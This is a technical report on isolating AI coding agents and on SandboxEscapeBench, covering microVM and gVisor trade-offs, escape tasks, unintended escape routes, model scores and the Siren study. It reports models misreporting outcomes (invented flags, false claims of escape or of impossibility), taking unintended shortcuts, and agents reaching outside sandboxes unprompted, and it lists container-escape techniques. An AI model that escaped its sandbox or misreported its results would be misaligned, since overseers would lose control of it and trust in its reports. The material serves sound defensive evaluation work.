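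The Kata Containers threat model also includes two features that owners may overlook. An owner can give the guest a real device, such as a network card, and can add memory, processors or devices while the guest is running. If the agent's sandbox uses either feature, the team should repeat the device check with that feature active.

Attackers who start from the agent's shell will rarely get through all of these layers, so a clean result is hard to interpret. Suppose they would defeat the monitor in 10% of exercises and, independently, the jailer in 10%. They would then reach the host in about 1% of exercises. If an update weakened the jailer so that it failed half the time, that figure would rise only to 5%, and the team probably wouldn't notice for years.

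Starting a separate run inside each layer is better. In one run, the attackers start with root in the guest. In another, a small test program runs under the jailer's restrictions in place of Firecracker and tries to open a file it shouldn't reach. A flag placed beyond each layer shows which one failed.

### What Edera's rerun does and doesn't show

Edera's product runs each pod in a small virtual machine, called a zone, on the Xen hypervisor. In *Container Escape Benchmark*, Edera reports that its zones blocked 16 of the 18 escape scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench. It calls one of the other two a mitigated class of kernel attack. The last one succeeded because the operator had mounted the host's filesystem in the zone. Edera tested its own product, and no one has replicated the results.

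The figure of 16 also combines different kinds of evidence. Edera tested 14 scenarios on a live cluster and assessed four only from the design, because they needed a kernel version or a runtime component that its product doesn't have. Dirty Pipe, for example, can't work in a zone because the zone's kernel is too new. It wouldn't work on a Docker host with a current kernel either, so such cases are weak evidence about the boundary. A more useful test would run an old kernel in a zone and check whether the exploit stays there. Edera argues that it would, which is plausible.

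The live tests of bad settings are more informative. Edera started a privileged pod with every capability and set it to share the host's process namespace. The capabilities worked but changed only the zone's own kernel, and the pod still saw only its own processes. When Edera also requested the host's network, its software refused to start the pod. If these results hold up, a separate kernel greatly reduces the danger of several misconfigurations taught in practice clusters.

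Despite the hypervisor boundary, Edera's testers used a host mount to read the host's password file and change its scheduled jobs. They didn't need a flaw in the hypervisor, because the operator had given the pod access to those files. In the company's words, "Edera isolates the workload, not the configuration that created it." As with a container, the fix is a policy that rejects host mounts.

Edera concludes that without such mounts, the expected escape rate for AI models falls from about 50% to zero. But blocking 18 known techniques doesn't show that a model couldn't find another one. Edera separately gave Claude Opus 4.6 root in a privileged zone, the product's documentation and several days to escape, and the model failed. This is a better test than replaying known attacks, but it is one attempt by one model, and the newer OpenAI model that found hundreds of kernel flaws might do better.

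An agent in a microVM can still affect the host through a shared project folder, even if nothing else is mounted. A team at the University of Cambridge is trialling Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in microVMs. According to the university's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, the agent can access only the project folder on the host's filesystem. It has its own Docker daemon inside the microVM, so it can build images without privileged mode or the host's control socket. But the agent can still change a build script in the project folder, and if a developer later runs that script on their laptop, it runs with the developer's rights. The Cambridge team therefore says that the sandbox doesn't replace reviewing the agent's changes. An exercise can test the review by having the referee add a harmless but suspicious line to a script and seeing whether anyone notices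 before running it.

### What the stronger boundary costs

Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker against two other monitors in 2020. The numbers are old, and AWS tested its own product, but it published the scripts and data.

Start-up time is unlikely to matter for a coding agent, because even a full second is short compared with a task that takes minutes. In a test that started 50 microVMs at once, 99% of those configured in advance booted within 146 milliseconds. The choice of guest kernel made a bigger difference than the choice of virtual machine monitor, since Ubuntu's standard kernel added about 900 milliseconds.

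Memory overhead depends heavily on the monitor. Firecracker used about 3 MB per microVM beyond the memory assigned to the guest, Cloud Hypervisor about 13 MB and QEMU about 131 MB. For 100 sandboxes, that is 0.3 GB with Firecracker and 13 GB with QEMU. Kata's overhead therefore depends on which monitor it uses. These figures exclude the memory that the guest kernel takes from the guest's allocation.

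Disk access was Firecracker's weak point. The physical disk could handle more than 340,000 small random reads per second, but a Firecracker guest managed only about 13,000 because Firecracker processed them one at a time. At those rates, a build that makes 100,000 such reads would spend about 8 seconds on them, compared with 0.3 seconds on the bare machine. The guest's cache would reduce that time for files it had already read. Firecracker also didn't ensure that written data had reached the disk, so a crash could lose it.

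Newer versions offer PCI, and AWS says turning it off may slow input and output. Owners who wanted faster disks may therefore have turned on the feature that had the 2026 memory flaw. A team should check whether its agents' builds need the extra speed before enabling PCI.

gVisor's document gives no measurements. It says that the Sentry leaves many operations to the host, where a guest kernel would keep its own copy of the data, and that this saves memory but is slower in some cases. An owner would have to time the agent's usual builds.

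Compatibility problems differ between the designs. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in a Firecracker microVM, except software that needs specific hardware. That exception matters for AI work because they had removed support for graphics processors. gVisor can run a program only if the Sentry implements the kernel features the program uses. Its developers deliberately leave out specialized features, so some debugging and network tools may fail. Tight network rules can also cause problems. In some of METR's strict Nitro sandboxes, the virtual machine has no network card and its clock gets no corrections. In others, services can't ping each other, and METR tells users to run tasks such as port scans elsewhere.

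### How much isolation to choose

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The advice recommends that organizations decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC ranks the isolation of computing resources on a scale, from running an agent alongside other workloads with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. A microVM on a shared server falls between these, since the hypervisor separates it from its neighbours but they all use the same processor and host kernel.

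The NCSC also warns that agents might find weaknesses in the sandbox itself, and advises organizations to use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly. For particularly risky work, it considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice. Anthropic treats virtual machines as one control among several, alongside limits on file access and outgoing traffic, and notes that credentials kept outside the sandbox cannot be stolen from it.

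For an agent that builds code from unreviewed repositories, a microVM with a virtual disk and no host mounts seems a sensible minimum, especially if the machine also runs other people's work. gVisor is a reasonable alternative where the owner can't run virtual machines and the agent's tools work with it. Dedicated hardware makes sense when a hypervisor flaw would be intolerable, because no one else's work is on the machine. An agent that escapes can still use any credentials and network routes the machine has, so the owner has to restrict those too.

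## SandboxEscapeBench: how a safe escape exercise was built

SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark that Edera ran against its own product, is also a good example of how to build an escape exercise. Researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI released it in March 2026, and Marchand and colleagues presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted capable models to break out of real containers without endangering a real machine. They also wanted each escape to show that the model had one particular skill, but early versions of the benchmark fell short of this goal.

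### The nested sandbox

The designers put the boundary under test inside a stronger one. From the outside in, the layers are:

1. **The evaluation framework.** Inspect passes the model's commands inwards and returns their output to the model.
2. **The virtual machine.** An Ubuntu machine plays the part of the host. The flag is one line of text in a file on its disk.
3. **The container.** It runs inside the virtual machine and has the planted weakness.
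4. **The agent's shell.** The model has one tool for running commands in the container and another for submitting the flag.

The virtual machine serves as the agent's host, so an agent that reads the flag there has completely escaped the container. The virtual machine is also a second sandbox, and AISI explains that a model that gets out of the container is still isolated from real infrastructure.

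Marchand and colleagues describe the outer layer as having no known vulnerabilities. That can't be true of the whole virtual machine in tasks that use a kernel flaw, because the container shares the virtual machine's kernel and the designers have to boot an old one. In those tasks, the hypervisor and the network rules around the machine protect the evaluators. A model that solves one of these tasks gains root in the virtual machine, which is the access an attacker needed to exploit the Kata and Firecracker flaws of 2026. A team that copies this layout should therefore keep its hypervisor fully patched, even if the software inside the virtual machine is old.

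Inspect also needs some protection, because it runs outside the sandbox and reads command output that the agent controls. AISI has said that agents may in future use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own code, and that it is considering defences. Until those exist, it seems wise to run Inspect on a machine that holds only the credentials Inspect needs.

### The attacker and the exclusions

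The designers try to make the model behave like the determined attacker in their threat model. They tell it that it is helping an ethical security company, that it may do whatever the challenge requires, and where the flag is. If the model replies without using a tool, the framework prompts it to continue. In the main runs, each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per attempt.

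This set-up suits a test of ability, since a model that refuses to try reveals little about what it can do. It doesn't test whether a model would try to escape on its own initiative. A second version of each task includes a hint that names the weakness. If a model succeeds only with the hint, it can exploit the weakness but has trouble finding it, so an owner can learn whether hiding configuration details would slow the model down.

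Nobody monitors the runs, so a successful escape is not evidence that the model could escape before a defender noticed. Marchand and colleagues caution against reading the scores as the likelihood of a full compromise in a defended production system.

SandboxEscapeBench excludes hypervisor attacks and hardware leaks only from its scoring. A model with root in the virtual machine and instructions that give it broad permission could still attack the hypervisor, so evaluators have to plan for this.

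All the planted weaknesses are publicly known, so the tasks don't require a model to discover a new flaw. OpenAI's kernel search is much better evidence about whether models can do that.

AISI's *SandboxBench*, by contrast, includes an open-ended escape with no specific vulnerability, along with challenges in which the agent tries to get data past a proxy or find credentials left in the environment. An owner who mainly fears that an agent will leak source code would learn more from those challenges than from another container escape.

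### Eighteen tasks

The 18 tasks cover three layers of container software, with four on orchestration, eight on the container engine and runtime, and six on the kernel. A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5. The table summarizes the ratings and the estimated time a professional would need.

| Level | What it takes | Tasks | Estimated time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct use of an obvious misconfiguration | Runtime: privileged mode, Docker control socket, writable host mount | Under 10 minutes |
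| 2 | A well-known technique and little searching | Orchestration: over-broad service account. Runtime: CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Kernel: shared process namespace | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | Knowledge of a specific weakness, or several steps | Runtime: two other capabilities, the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024. Kernel: Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, a control-group flaw | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | Research, compiling code or an attack in several phases | Orchestration: a flaw in copying files from pods, a flaw in network routing | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
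| 5 | Deep understanding of the system | Orchestration: a flaw in the container engine CRI-O. Kernel: a flaw in eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, and one in packet sockets | 1 to 2 hours |

Eight of the tasks use misconfigurations, which together cover all six classes from the practice clusters. The other ten use disclosed flaws with CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024. All tasks at levels 1 and 2 use misconfigurations, and all tasks at levels 4 and 5 use disclosed flaws, so a model's score at these levels also gives some indication of whether better configuration or faster patching would have stopped it.

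The time estimates assume someone who knows container escapes, has internet access, knows that an escape is the goal and takes a fairly direct path. Real attackers would also spend time on dead ends. The estimates don't rise steadily with the level. Some level 3 tasks should take up to two hours, while neither level 4 task should take much more than one hour. The levels therefore partly reflect how specialized the work is, as well as how long it takes.

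Two more experts rated the tasks independently, without seeing the first expert's ratings. The designers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the raters' actual disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The version for ordered scales counts a wide gap between two ratings as more disagreement than a narrow one. The result was 0.816, so the raters disagreed about 18% as much as chance would predict.

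The raters agreed less on individual tasks than alpha suggests. Any two raters gave the same level to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks. Alpha is still high because most differences were one level and none exceeded two, so the raters largely agreed on which tasks were easy and which were hard. But the third rater put Dirty Pipe and the 2019 runc flaw at level 5 instead of 3, and the CRI-O flaw at 3 instead of 5. Level 4 is the least certain because it contains only two tasks, and the second rater put both at level 3.

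An owner who uses the benchmark can put more trust in a comparison between bad settings and disclosed flaws than in one between neighbouring levels. The third rater placed all eight bad settings at levels 1 and 2 and all ten disclosed flaws at level 3 or above. The first rater differed on only two of the settings, which involved unusual capabilities.

### Checking that a task measures the right thing

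*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions for trusting a benchmark of this kind. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the score correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In one, which simulates airline customer service, a program that returned only empty answers passed 38% of the tasks, because some of the customers' requests were impossible to fulfil and the benchmark counted doing nothing as the right response.

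SandboxEscapeBench's reference solutions show that each task is solvable, which is one half of task validity. They can't show that there is no easier way to solve it, so Marchand and colleagues used Zhu and colleagues' checklist to look for shortcuts.

That checklist also says to isolate the agent completely from the correct answer. An escape exercise can't quite do this, because the answer has to sit just beyond the boundary. Any unintended way to reach it is a flaw in the exercise, so escape tasks are unusually easy to design badly.

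Exact matching of the flag provides most of the outcome validity. The framework compares the model's submitted string with the real flag and ignores any claim of success, which matters because some models claimed to have escaped when they hadn't. Models can make a practically unlimited number of submissions, which is safe only if they can't guess the flag, so a long random string is the safest choice. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that models often tried to guess flags in the hacking benchmark Cybench but never succeeded.

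Exact matching can still miss an escape. An agent might take control of the virtual machine and then crash it before reading the file. Marchand and colleagues count this as a failure because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the attack. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an owner checking a configuration should record such a crash as a possible vulnerability. An agent that alters the host without reading the flag would also score nothing.

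safety-research's *AgentEscapeBench*, another escape benchmark built on Inspect, verifies escapes differently. The model works in a disposable virtual machine and has to produce a program that breaks out of a given sandbox. The framework then runs that program in a fresh virtual machine. An escape therefore counts only if it works again from a clean start, and nothing the model left behind in its own machine can help. The disadvantage is that the model doesn't have to explore an unfamiliar sandbox from inside, as an agent in a real deployment would.

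AgentEscapeBench also includes controls, which are deliberately easy versions of its tasks. According to safety-research's *Sandbox Families*, one Firecracker control attaches the flag to the microVM as a disk, while the real task attaches no extra disks. If a model fails the control, something is probably wrong with the range or with how the model uses its tools, so its failure on the real task is weak evidence about Firecracker. An in-house team could add a control to almost any exercise with one extra run.

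### Four routes nobody planned

Two of the four unintended routes that models found during development went through the virtual machine's login service, which the container could reach over the network. The designers had built the machine with Vagrant, a tool that creates virtual machines from a text description. Vagrant's ready-made images come with a publicly documented password and login key. One model guessed the password, and another downloaded the key. Vagrant normally replaces this key with a unique one when a machine starts, but the benchmark's configuration had turned that off.

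The designers fixed two mistakes by turning off password logins and letting Vagrant replace the key. These mistakes were more serious than the others because they weren't limited to one task. A model that knew about them could probably have passed most of the benchmark without knowing anything about containers.

The other two routes used a different kernel flaw from the one the designers had planted. In the packet-socket task, a model exploited an easier flaw in eBPF, and the designers then disabled eBPF in that kernel. In the eBPF task, Claude Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW, an older flaw that was also present, even though a compiled exploit for the intended flaw was in a directory it could read. A model that runs a finished exploit demonstrates much less skill than one that writes its own, so a reviewer should look for files like this.

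The repair to the eBPF task is the least convincing of the four. The designers left Dirty COW in place and removed the container's capability to create device files, but the escape route they describe doesn't seem to depend on that capability. Repeating the old attack after making the same change would show whether it still works.

Old software makes such surprises likely, because a kernel old enough to have the planted flaw may also have many others. A simple precaution is to use the newest version that still has the planted flaw. The eBPF task ran kernel 4.4.1. Version 4.4.26 fixed Dirty COW and version 4.4.110 fixed the eBPF flaw, so a version just before 4.4.110 would have had the eBPF flaw without Dirty COW. Putting the flaw back into a current kernel would leave even fewer unintended flaws, but it takes more work and may not be possible if the surrounding code has changed.

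None of this requires bad intent from the model. For measurement purposes, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. SandboxEscapeBench's instructions were also ambiguous about which methods were allowed. One part permitted anything necessary, while another required the model to use a weakness in the container runtime, the configuration or the kernel. A model that logs in with a default password follows the first instruction but arguably breaks the second.

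Clearer rules would help, but they are harder to write for an escape exercise than for most others. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a rule for CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which models attack known flaws. CAISI now tells the model that it must use the flaw described in the task and any other route counts as a failure. SandboxEscapeBench can't do this without revealing the weakness. It could still rule out whole categories of routes, for example by stating that logging in to the host with a password or key doesn't count.

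### Reviewing the range

The designers knew container security well, but their range still had a default password. A team building its own range should therefore set aside time to attack it before measuring anything.

Checking for unusual scores is an easy first step in finding flawed tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut, and if they consistently fail easy ones, those tasks may be impossible. Scores are weak evidence of a shortcut that helps with every task equally, as the default logins did, so someone also has to review what the agents did.

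Transcripts of long runs are too much for people to read in full, so CAISI used language models to search them. It found that these models were much more reliable when given the intended solution. It also helped to start with model reviewers that flagged too much, compare the verdicts of several, and have people check the results. CAISI recommends repeating the review for each new model tested, since it may find new loopholes.

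When Marchand and colleagues had a Claude model review their transcripts, it sometimes refused to give a verdict, mostly on tasks with exploits that it seemed to treat as harmful. A person has to read those transcripts, which include some of the ones that most need review. Asking the agent whether it took a shortcut can't replace this review. AISI reports that every model it tested for such shortcuts attempted them, and that the models didn't reliably admit it.

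Ordinary code can catch simpler problems. Marchand and colleagues counted the commands in each run, recorded why it ended, and confirmed that every model had the same instructions. A run with no commands, or one that ended because of a network error, shouldn't count as evidence that the sandbox held.

One round of repairs is rarely enough. In the exercise where OpenClaw identified its operator, AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding more inventive ways to recover the same information. Reviewers of a range should therefore attack it again after each repair and stop only after several attempts find nothing new.

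The agents in SandboxEscapeBench could use the internet. CAISI now limits internet access in its own cyber evaluations to installing packages and visiting approved sites. A list of approved sites would have stopped the download of Vagrant's key only if it left out the popular code-sharing site that hosts the key. Blocking the container from reaching the virtual machine's login service would have closed both login routes, even with the default password and key still in place.

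### What to publish and what to keep

AISI published the benchmark's code and the tools for building the outer sandbox. For security and to protect the integrity of the evaluation, it limited the public tasks to known vulnerability classes and kept a private test set for its own use.

The direct risk from the public tasks seems small because the weaknesses are already well known. Marchand and colleagues cite an earlier public source for each one, in many cases with a working exploit. They also point out that anyone can already test a model's ability to escape by telling it to attack an ordinary host, which is more dangerous than using their range. Publishing a safe range therefore gives careful evaluators a better option while adding little to what reckless evaluators can already do.

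The stronger objection is that a range with automatic scoring can also train a model to escape, because each captured flag clearly signals success and the software can repeat the exercise thousands of times. The public tasks would mainly teach old flaws and common misconfigurations, but some of the skills, such as examining an unfamiliar container for weak points, would probably help a model exploit new flaws too. Once the code is public, the designers can't prevent this use, so they can only limit it by leaving out the kinds of weakness they least want a model to practise on.

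In return, outsiders can find mistakes and reuse the tasks, as Edera did. Openness has also helped SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose logs of submitted runs are public. When users discovered that agents could look up future fixes in a project's history, others could use the logs to check how much this had affected the rankings.

Private tasks don't get this scrutiny. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, and several models passed some of its tasks without using the intended flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a specific bug, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead.

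Public tasks become less useful as measurements over time because models may have trained on the solutions, and because an agent with internet access may look them up during the test. CAISI caught GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 finding Cybench flags in solutions posted online. CAISI suggests that designers share solutions only on request, or at least make them harder for automated programs to collect. Marchand and colleagues printed parts of successful escapes in their paper, which helps readers judge the evidence but puts more solutions where future models may train on them.

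A private set of tasks can reveal this kind of memorization. A model that does far better on public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty is probably recalling some of the answers. The comparison works only if the same experts rate the difficulty of both sets and both sets go through the same search for shortcuts.

An in-house team has less reason to publish whole tasks. Once it has repaired its own systems, it can share the root cause of each weakness and the fix with other sandbox owners, while keeping the flags, prepared solutions and production configuration details private. Other defenders still get most of the benefit, and the team can reuse the same test range for its next model.

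## SandboxEscapeBench: what models achieved and how to read it

In the benchmark's first round, Marchand and colleagues ran nine models five times on each of the 18 tasks (90 runs per model), with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The two best models escaped in about half of their runs. A newer model has since solved every task, so these results are out of date, but they still help explain why escape attempts succeed or fail.

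| Model | Share of runs with an escape | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

The overall scores hide a steep drop between difficulty levels. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both scored 0.40 at level 3 and never succeeded at levels 4 and 5. For Opus, the published figures imply a perfect record on the easy tasks: 0.49 of 90 runs is 44 escapes, level 3 accounts for 14 of them, and the other 30 equal the total number of runs at levels 1 and 2. (GPT-5's 0.50 would need 45 escapes, one more than its results by level allow, so one of its figures is probably slightly off.)

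The six tasks at levels 1 and 2 match the six classes of misconfiguration from the practice clusters. A model like Opus 4.5 will probably escape a sandbox with one of these weaknesses if it tries. Smaller models also often managed the most direct of these escapes, but did much worse when they had to adapt or compile an exploit.

Many runs cost about $1 at the time, so an attacker would pay around $2.50 per escape on a task that a model solves in 40% of runs.

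### How much 14 escapes in 35 runs can tell

Level 3 has seven tasks, so each model had 35 runs there, and 14 escapes give the rate of 0.40. Marchand and colleagues report a Wilson score interval of 0.26 to 0.56 around it. This type of interval works reasonably well with few runs and never extends below 0 or above 1. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

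With *p* = 0.40 and *n* = 35, the centre is 0.410 and the half-width is 0.154, which gives the published limits.

The formula treats the 35 runs as independent, but five runs on the same task share the same weakness. In the extreme case, a model either always solves a task or never does, so the repeats add no information and there are only seven independent results. With *n* = 7, the formula gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.73. If an owner wants to know how a model would do on other weaknesses of similar difficulty, the right interval is probably wider than the one for 35 runs and narrower than this one.

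An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so the chance of at least one escape in five runs may matter more to the sandbox's owner than the rate per run. With five runs on each of the seven level 3 tasks, 14 escapes is an average rate of 40%. If every task had a 40% chance per run, a model would solve each one at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But if all 14 escapes came from four tasks, the model would have solved only four of the seven, or 57%. A team that runs its own exercise should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average.

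Marchand and colleagues also say that Opus 4.5 solved "56% of samples", which seems to conflict with 0.49. They may mean that it solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which would fit the other results if it solved all six easy tasks and four at level 3. But the paper generally uses "sample" for a single run, and 56% of 90 runs would be about 50 escapes, six more than a rate of 0.49 implies. The paper doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, so 0.49 is the safer figure.

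### What more tokens buy

The success rate rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues counted how many of the finished runs would have succeeded if stopped earlier, rather than running a separate experiment for each budget. This makes good use of the data, but a model that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

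The steady rise is an average over very different tasks. If a model needs 10,000 tokens for one task, 100,000 for another and a million for a third, each tenfold increase in the budget adds one solved task. The average then rises steadily, although each task goes abruptly from never solved to always solved. So a failure at 100,000 tokens is poor evidence that the model can't exploit a particular weakness.

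The weakness also affects whether an attacker should use tokens on one long attempt or many short ones. In the task with the CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH capability, which lets a process bypass permission checks on reading files, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, perhaps because the escape requires a minimum amount of work. In the task with a shared process namespace, some successful runs were short and others long.

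If an escape takes a million tokens, 25 attempts of 100,000 tokens each will all fail, while a single attempt of 2.5 million can succeed. But if each short attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeds is about 93%. In that case, limiting the length of an agent's session provides little protection if the agent can keep starting new ones.

The agents in the benchmark were fairly simple. Marchand and colleagues expect that persistent memory, web search or better planning could raise the scores, so an owner shouldn't treat them as an upper limit on what the same models can do.

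### Hints helped one model much more than the other

Marchand and colleagues ran the hinted version of the tasks with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models a lot, so the search had been taking up much of their early effort. With larger budgets, the hints doubled Opus's success on the hard tasks and greatly reduced the number of tokens it needed, but GPT-5 gained little.

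Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learns useful things about the container while it explores, and that a hint makes it narrow its search too soon. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 usually found the weakness without the hint and got stuck writing the exploit. Comparing two models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Withholding configuration details from a model like Opus may slow it down, but this is a weak defence. The model can look up the kernel version itself, and an outsider who plants instructions in a web page can name the flaw there. If the threat model includes a well-informed outsider, the team should run the exercise with hints.

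### Newer models and a saturated benchmark

Marchand and colleagues later added five newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original. One of the new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once and escaped in 76 of its 90 runs, or about 84%. Only 65 of the 90 runs were at levels 1 to 3, so at least 11 of the escapes must have been at levels 4 and 5, where no model had succeeded in the first round.

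Part of the jump from Opus 4.5 may be due to the larger budget, but Mythos Preview was also well ahead of the other models that had the same budget. Claude Opus 4.6 escaped in 59 runs and GPT-5.5 in 58. GPT-5.4-Pro escaped in between 49 and 60 runs, depending on whether its 30 recorded failures include the 11 runs that ended because of provider errors.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability a "step-change". They were most concerned that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack, which is close to what the hardest tasks require. They were writing for Anthropic about its own model, but the escape results from Oxford and AISI are consistent with their assessment.

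GPT-5.5 did not match Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench, although Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a common objection that it did so on a range of cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview had 76 escapes and GPT-5.5 had 58. GPT-5.5 also broke its own sandbox in 15 of its failed runs, but even if all of those had been escapes, its total would have been 73.

Evidence about later models comes mostly from other tests. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on skills such as exploit development. The card also covers Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. A sandbox-escape test of Fable 5 would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8, so an evaluator needs to know which safeguards were on.

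SandboxEscapeBench can't show much further progress because a model has already solved all 18 tasks. Later models can improve only on how often they escape the sandbox, as the next part explains. The benchmark is still useful for comparing smaller models and for testing whether a particular agent can exploit common mistakes. To measure the strongest models, evaluators need harder targets, such as the Firecracker and browser sandboxes in AgentEscapeBench from safety-research.

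### When the sandbox crashes

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with an unresponsive sandbox. Marchand and colleagues found such cases with a program that searched for runs whose final commands all failed with the same error code. The program then compared the output with known signs of a breakdown.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs with a broken sandbox | Median point at which it broke |
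|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 16% of the way through |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 30 | 19 | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 5% |

The last column counts the model's turns. In a typical failed run, Mythos Preview spent more than four-fifths of its turns on a sandbox that no longer worked, so its failures are not evidence that the tasks were too hard or the budget too small. It might well have succeeded if someone had restarted the sandbox.

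The benchmark scores a crash as a failure on the assumption that it would end a real attack. That assumption is weaker on a platform that restarts failed machines automatically. If an exploit works 60% of the time and otherwise crashes the host, an attacker who gets a second try will succeed 84% of the time. The owner should set an alert for host crashes and keep the agent stopped until someone has found the cause.

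Some crashes matter much more than others. Across the newer models, the program found 75 broken sandboxes. In 57 of these, the damage was in the container software or the pod, including 13 runs that ended with a corrupted shell, almost all of them by GPT-5.4-Pro. An agent that corrupts its own shell loses its workspace but may not get any closer to the host.

In the other 18, the virtual machine itself stopped responding, typically after a kernel exploit. This is serious for a defender even if no data leaked, because commands from inside the container brought down the machine meant to contain them. In production, every other workload on that host would have stopped too. A team should therefore record which layer failed.

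### Why an agent's own report can't decide a test

The Claude model that reviewed one run per task for Marchand and colleagues found false claims of escape in 70% of DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, 30% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 7.7% of GPT-5.2's. It found none from GPT-5 or the Claude models. These percentages rest on few cases, as GPT-5.2's rate is consistent with a single run out of 13.

On one of the runc tasks, two models gave misleading reports in opposite directions. After 22 turns, DeepSeek-R1 reported that it had read the flag and submitted an invented one. GPT-5.2 also submitted an invented flag, but wrote that escape from the sandbox was impossible, even though a reference solution existed. Exact matching of the flag exposes a false claim of success immediately. A false claim that escape is impossible is more dangerous for the sandbox's owner, because a team that relied on it would record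 that the sandbox had passed despite a known escape route.

In 92% of its failed runs, GPT-5.2 also stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens, often after 20 to 30 commands. GPT-5-mini did this in 60% of its failed runs, while the Claude models always continued to the token limit.

GPT-5.2's low score may be at least partly because it was less willing than GPT-5 to attempt the escapes. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have accidentally weakened its skills as an agent. But its messages contained refusals in about 46% of runs, such as demands for proof of authorization, and the paper attributes many of the failures of such models to refusals. An owner can't rely on that unwillingness, because someone may find a way around it or replace the model.

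A team that uses a model as its attacker should check that the model was still trying when each run ended. A simple search for refusals isn't enough, because GPT-5.5 used language that resembled a refusal in 36% of its runs, largely after it had broken the sandbox and couldn't continue.

### From the benchmark to a deployed agent

The chance that a deployed agent escapes through a known weakness is the product of four probabilities: that the weakness exists, that the agent tries to use it, that the attempt works, and that nobody stops it in time. SandboxEscapeBench measures only whether the attempt works, because in its runs the weakness is planted, the model is told to escape, and there is no monitoring.

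The planted weaknesses occur in real products. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of software for running AI-written code, found that Daytona started containers in privileged mode by default, which switched off system-call filtering, AppArmor and user namespaces. Its copy of runc had all the relevant fixes, so an owner who checked only for updates would have missed this level 1 weakness.

Anthropic built a separate test, Siren, to study whether agents try to leave a sandbox without being told to. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something helpful outside them. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that they clearly misused what they found in only 0.6%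 to 1.6% of cases. The figure was 25.8% for the older Mythos 5, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt models, and Anthropic cautions that the rates don't estimate how often models reach outside the sandbox in real use. The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test, as Sonnet 5.5 did in 67% of scenarios. Describing the sandbox and its rules in the instructions is an easy precaution, and recent models given such instructions reached outside the sandbox in about 2% of cases or fewer.

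Suppose that one company in 20 has a level 1 weakness in its sandboxes, that agents there try to use it in 2% of tasks, and that monitoring stops half of these attempts while the rest succeed. These invented numbers give an average of one escape per 2,000 tasks across all the companies. But a company usually creates all its sandboxes from one template, so the companies with the weakness would have one escape per 100 tasks and the others would have none of this kind. A company therefore gains much more from finding out whether its template has the weakness than from a more precise estimate of the model's success rate.

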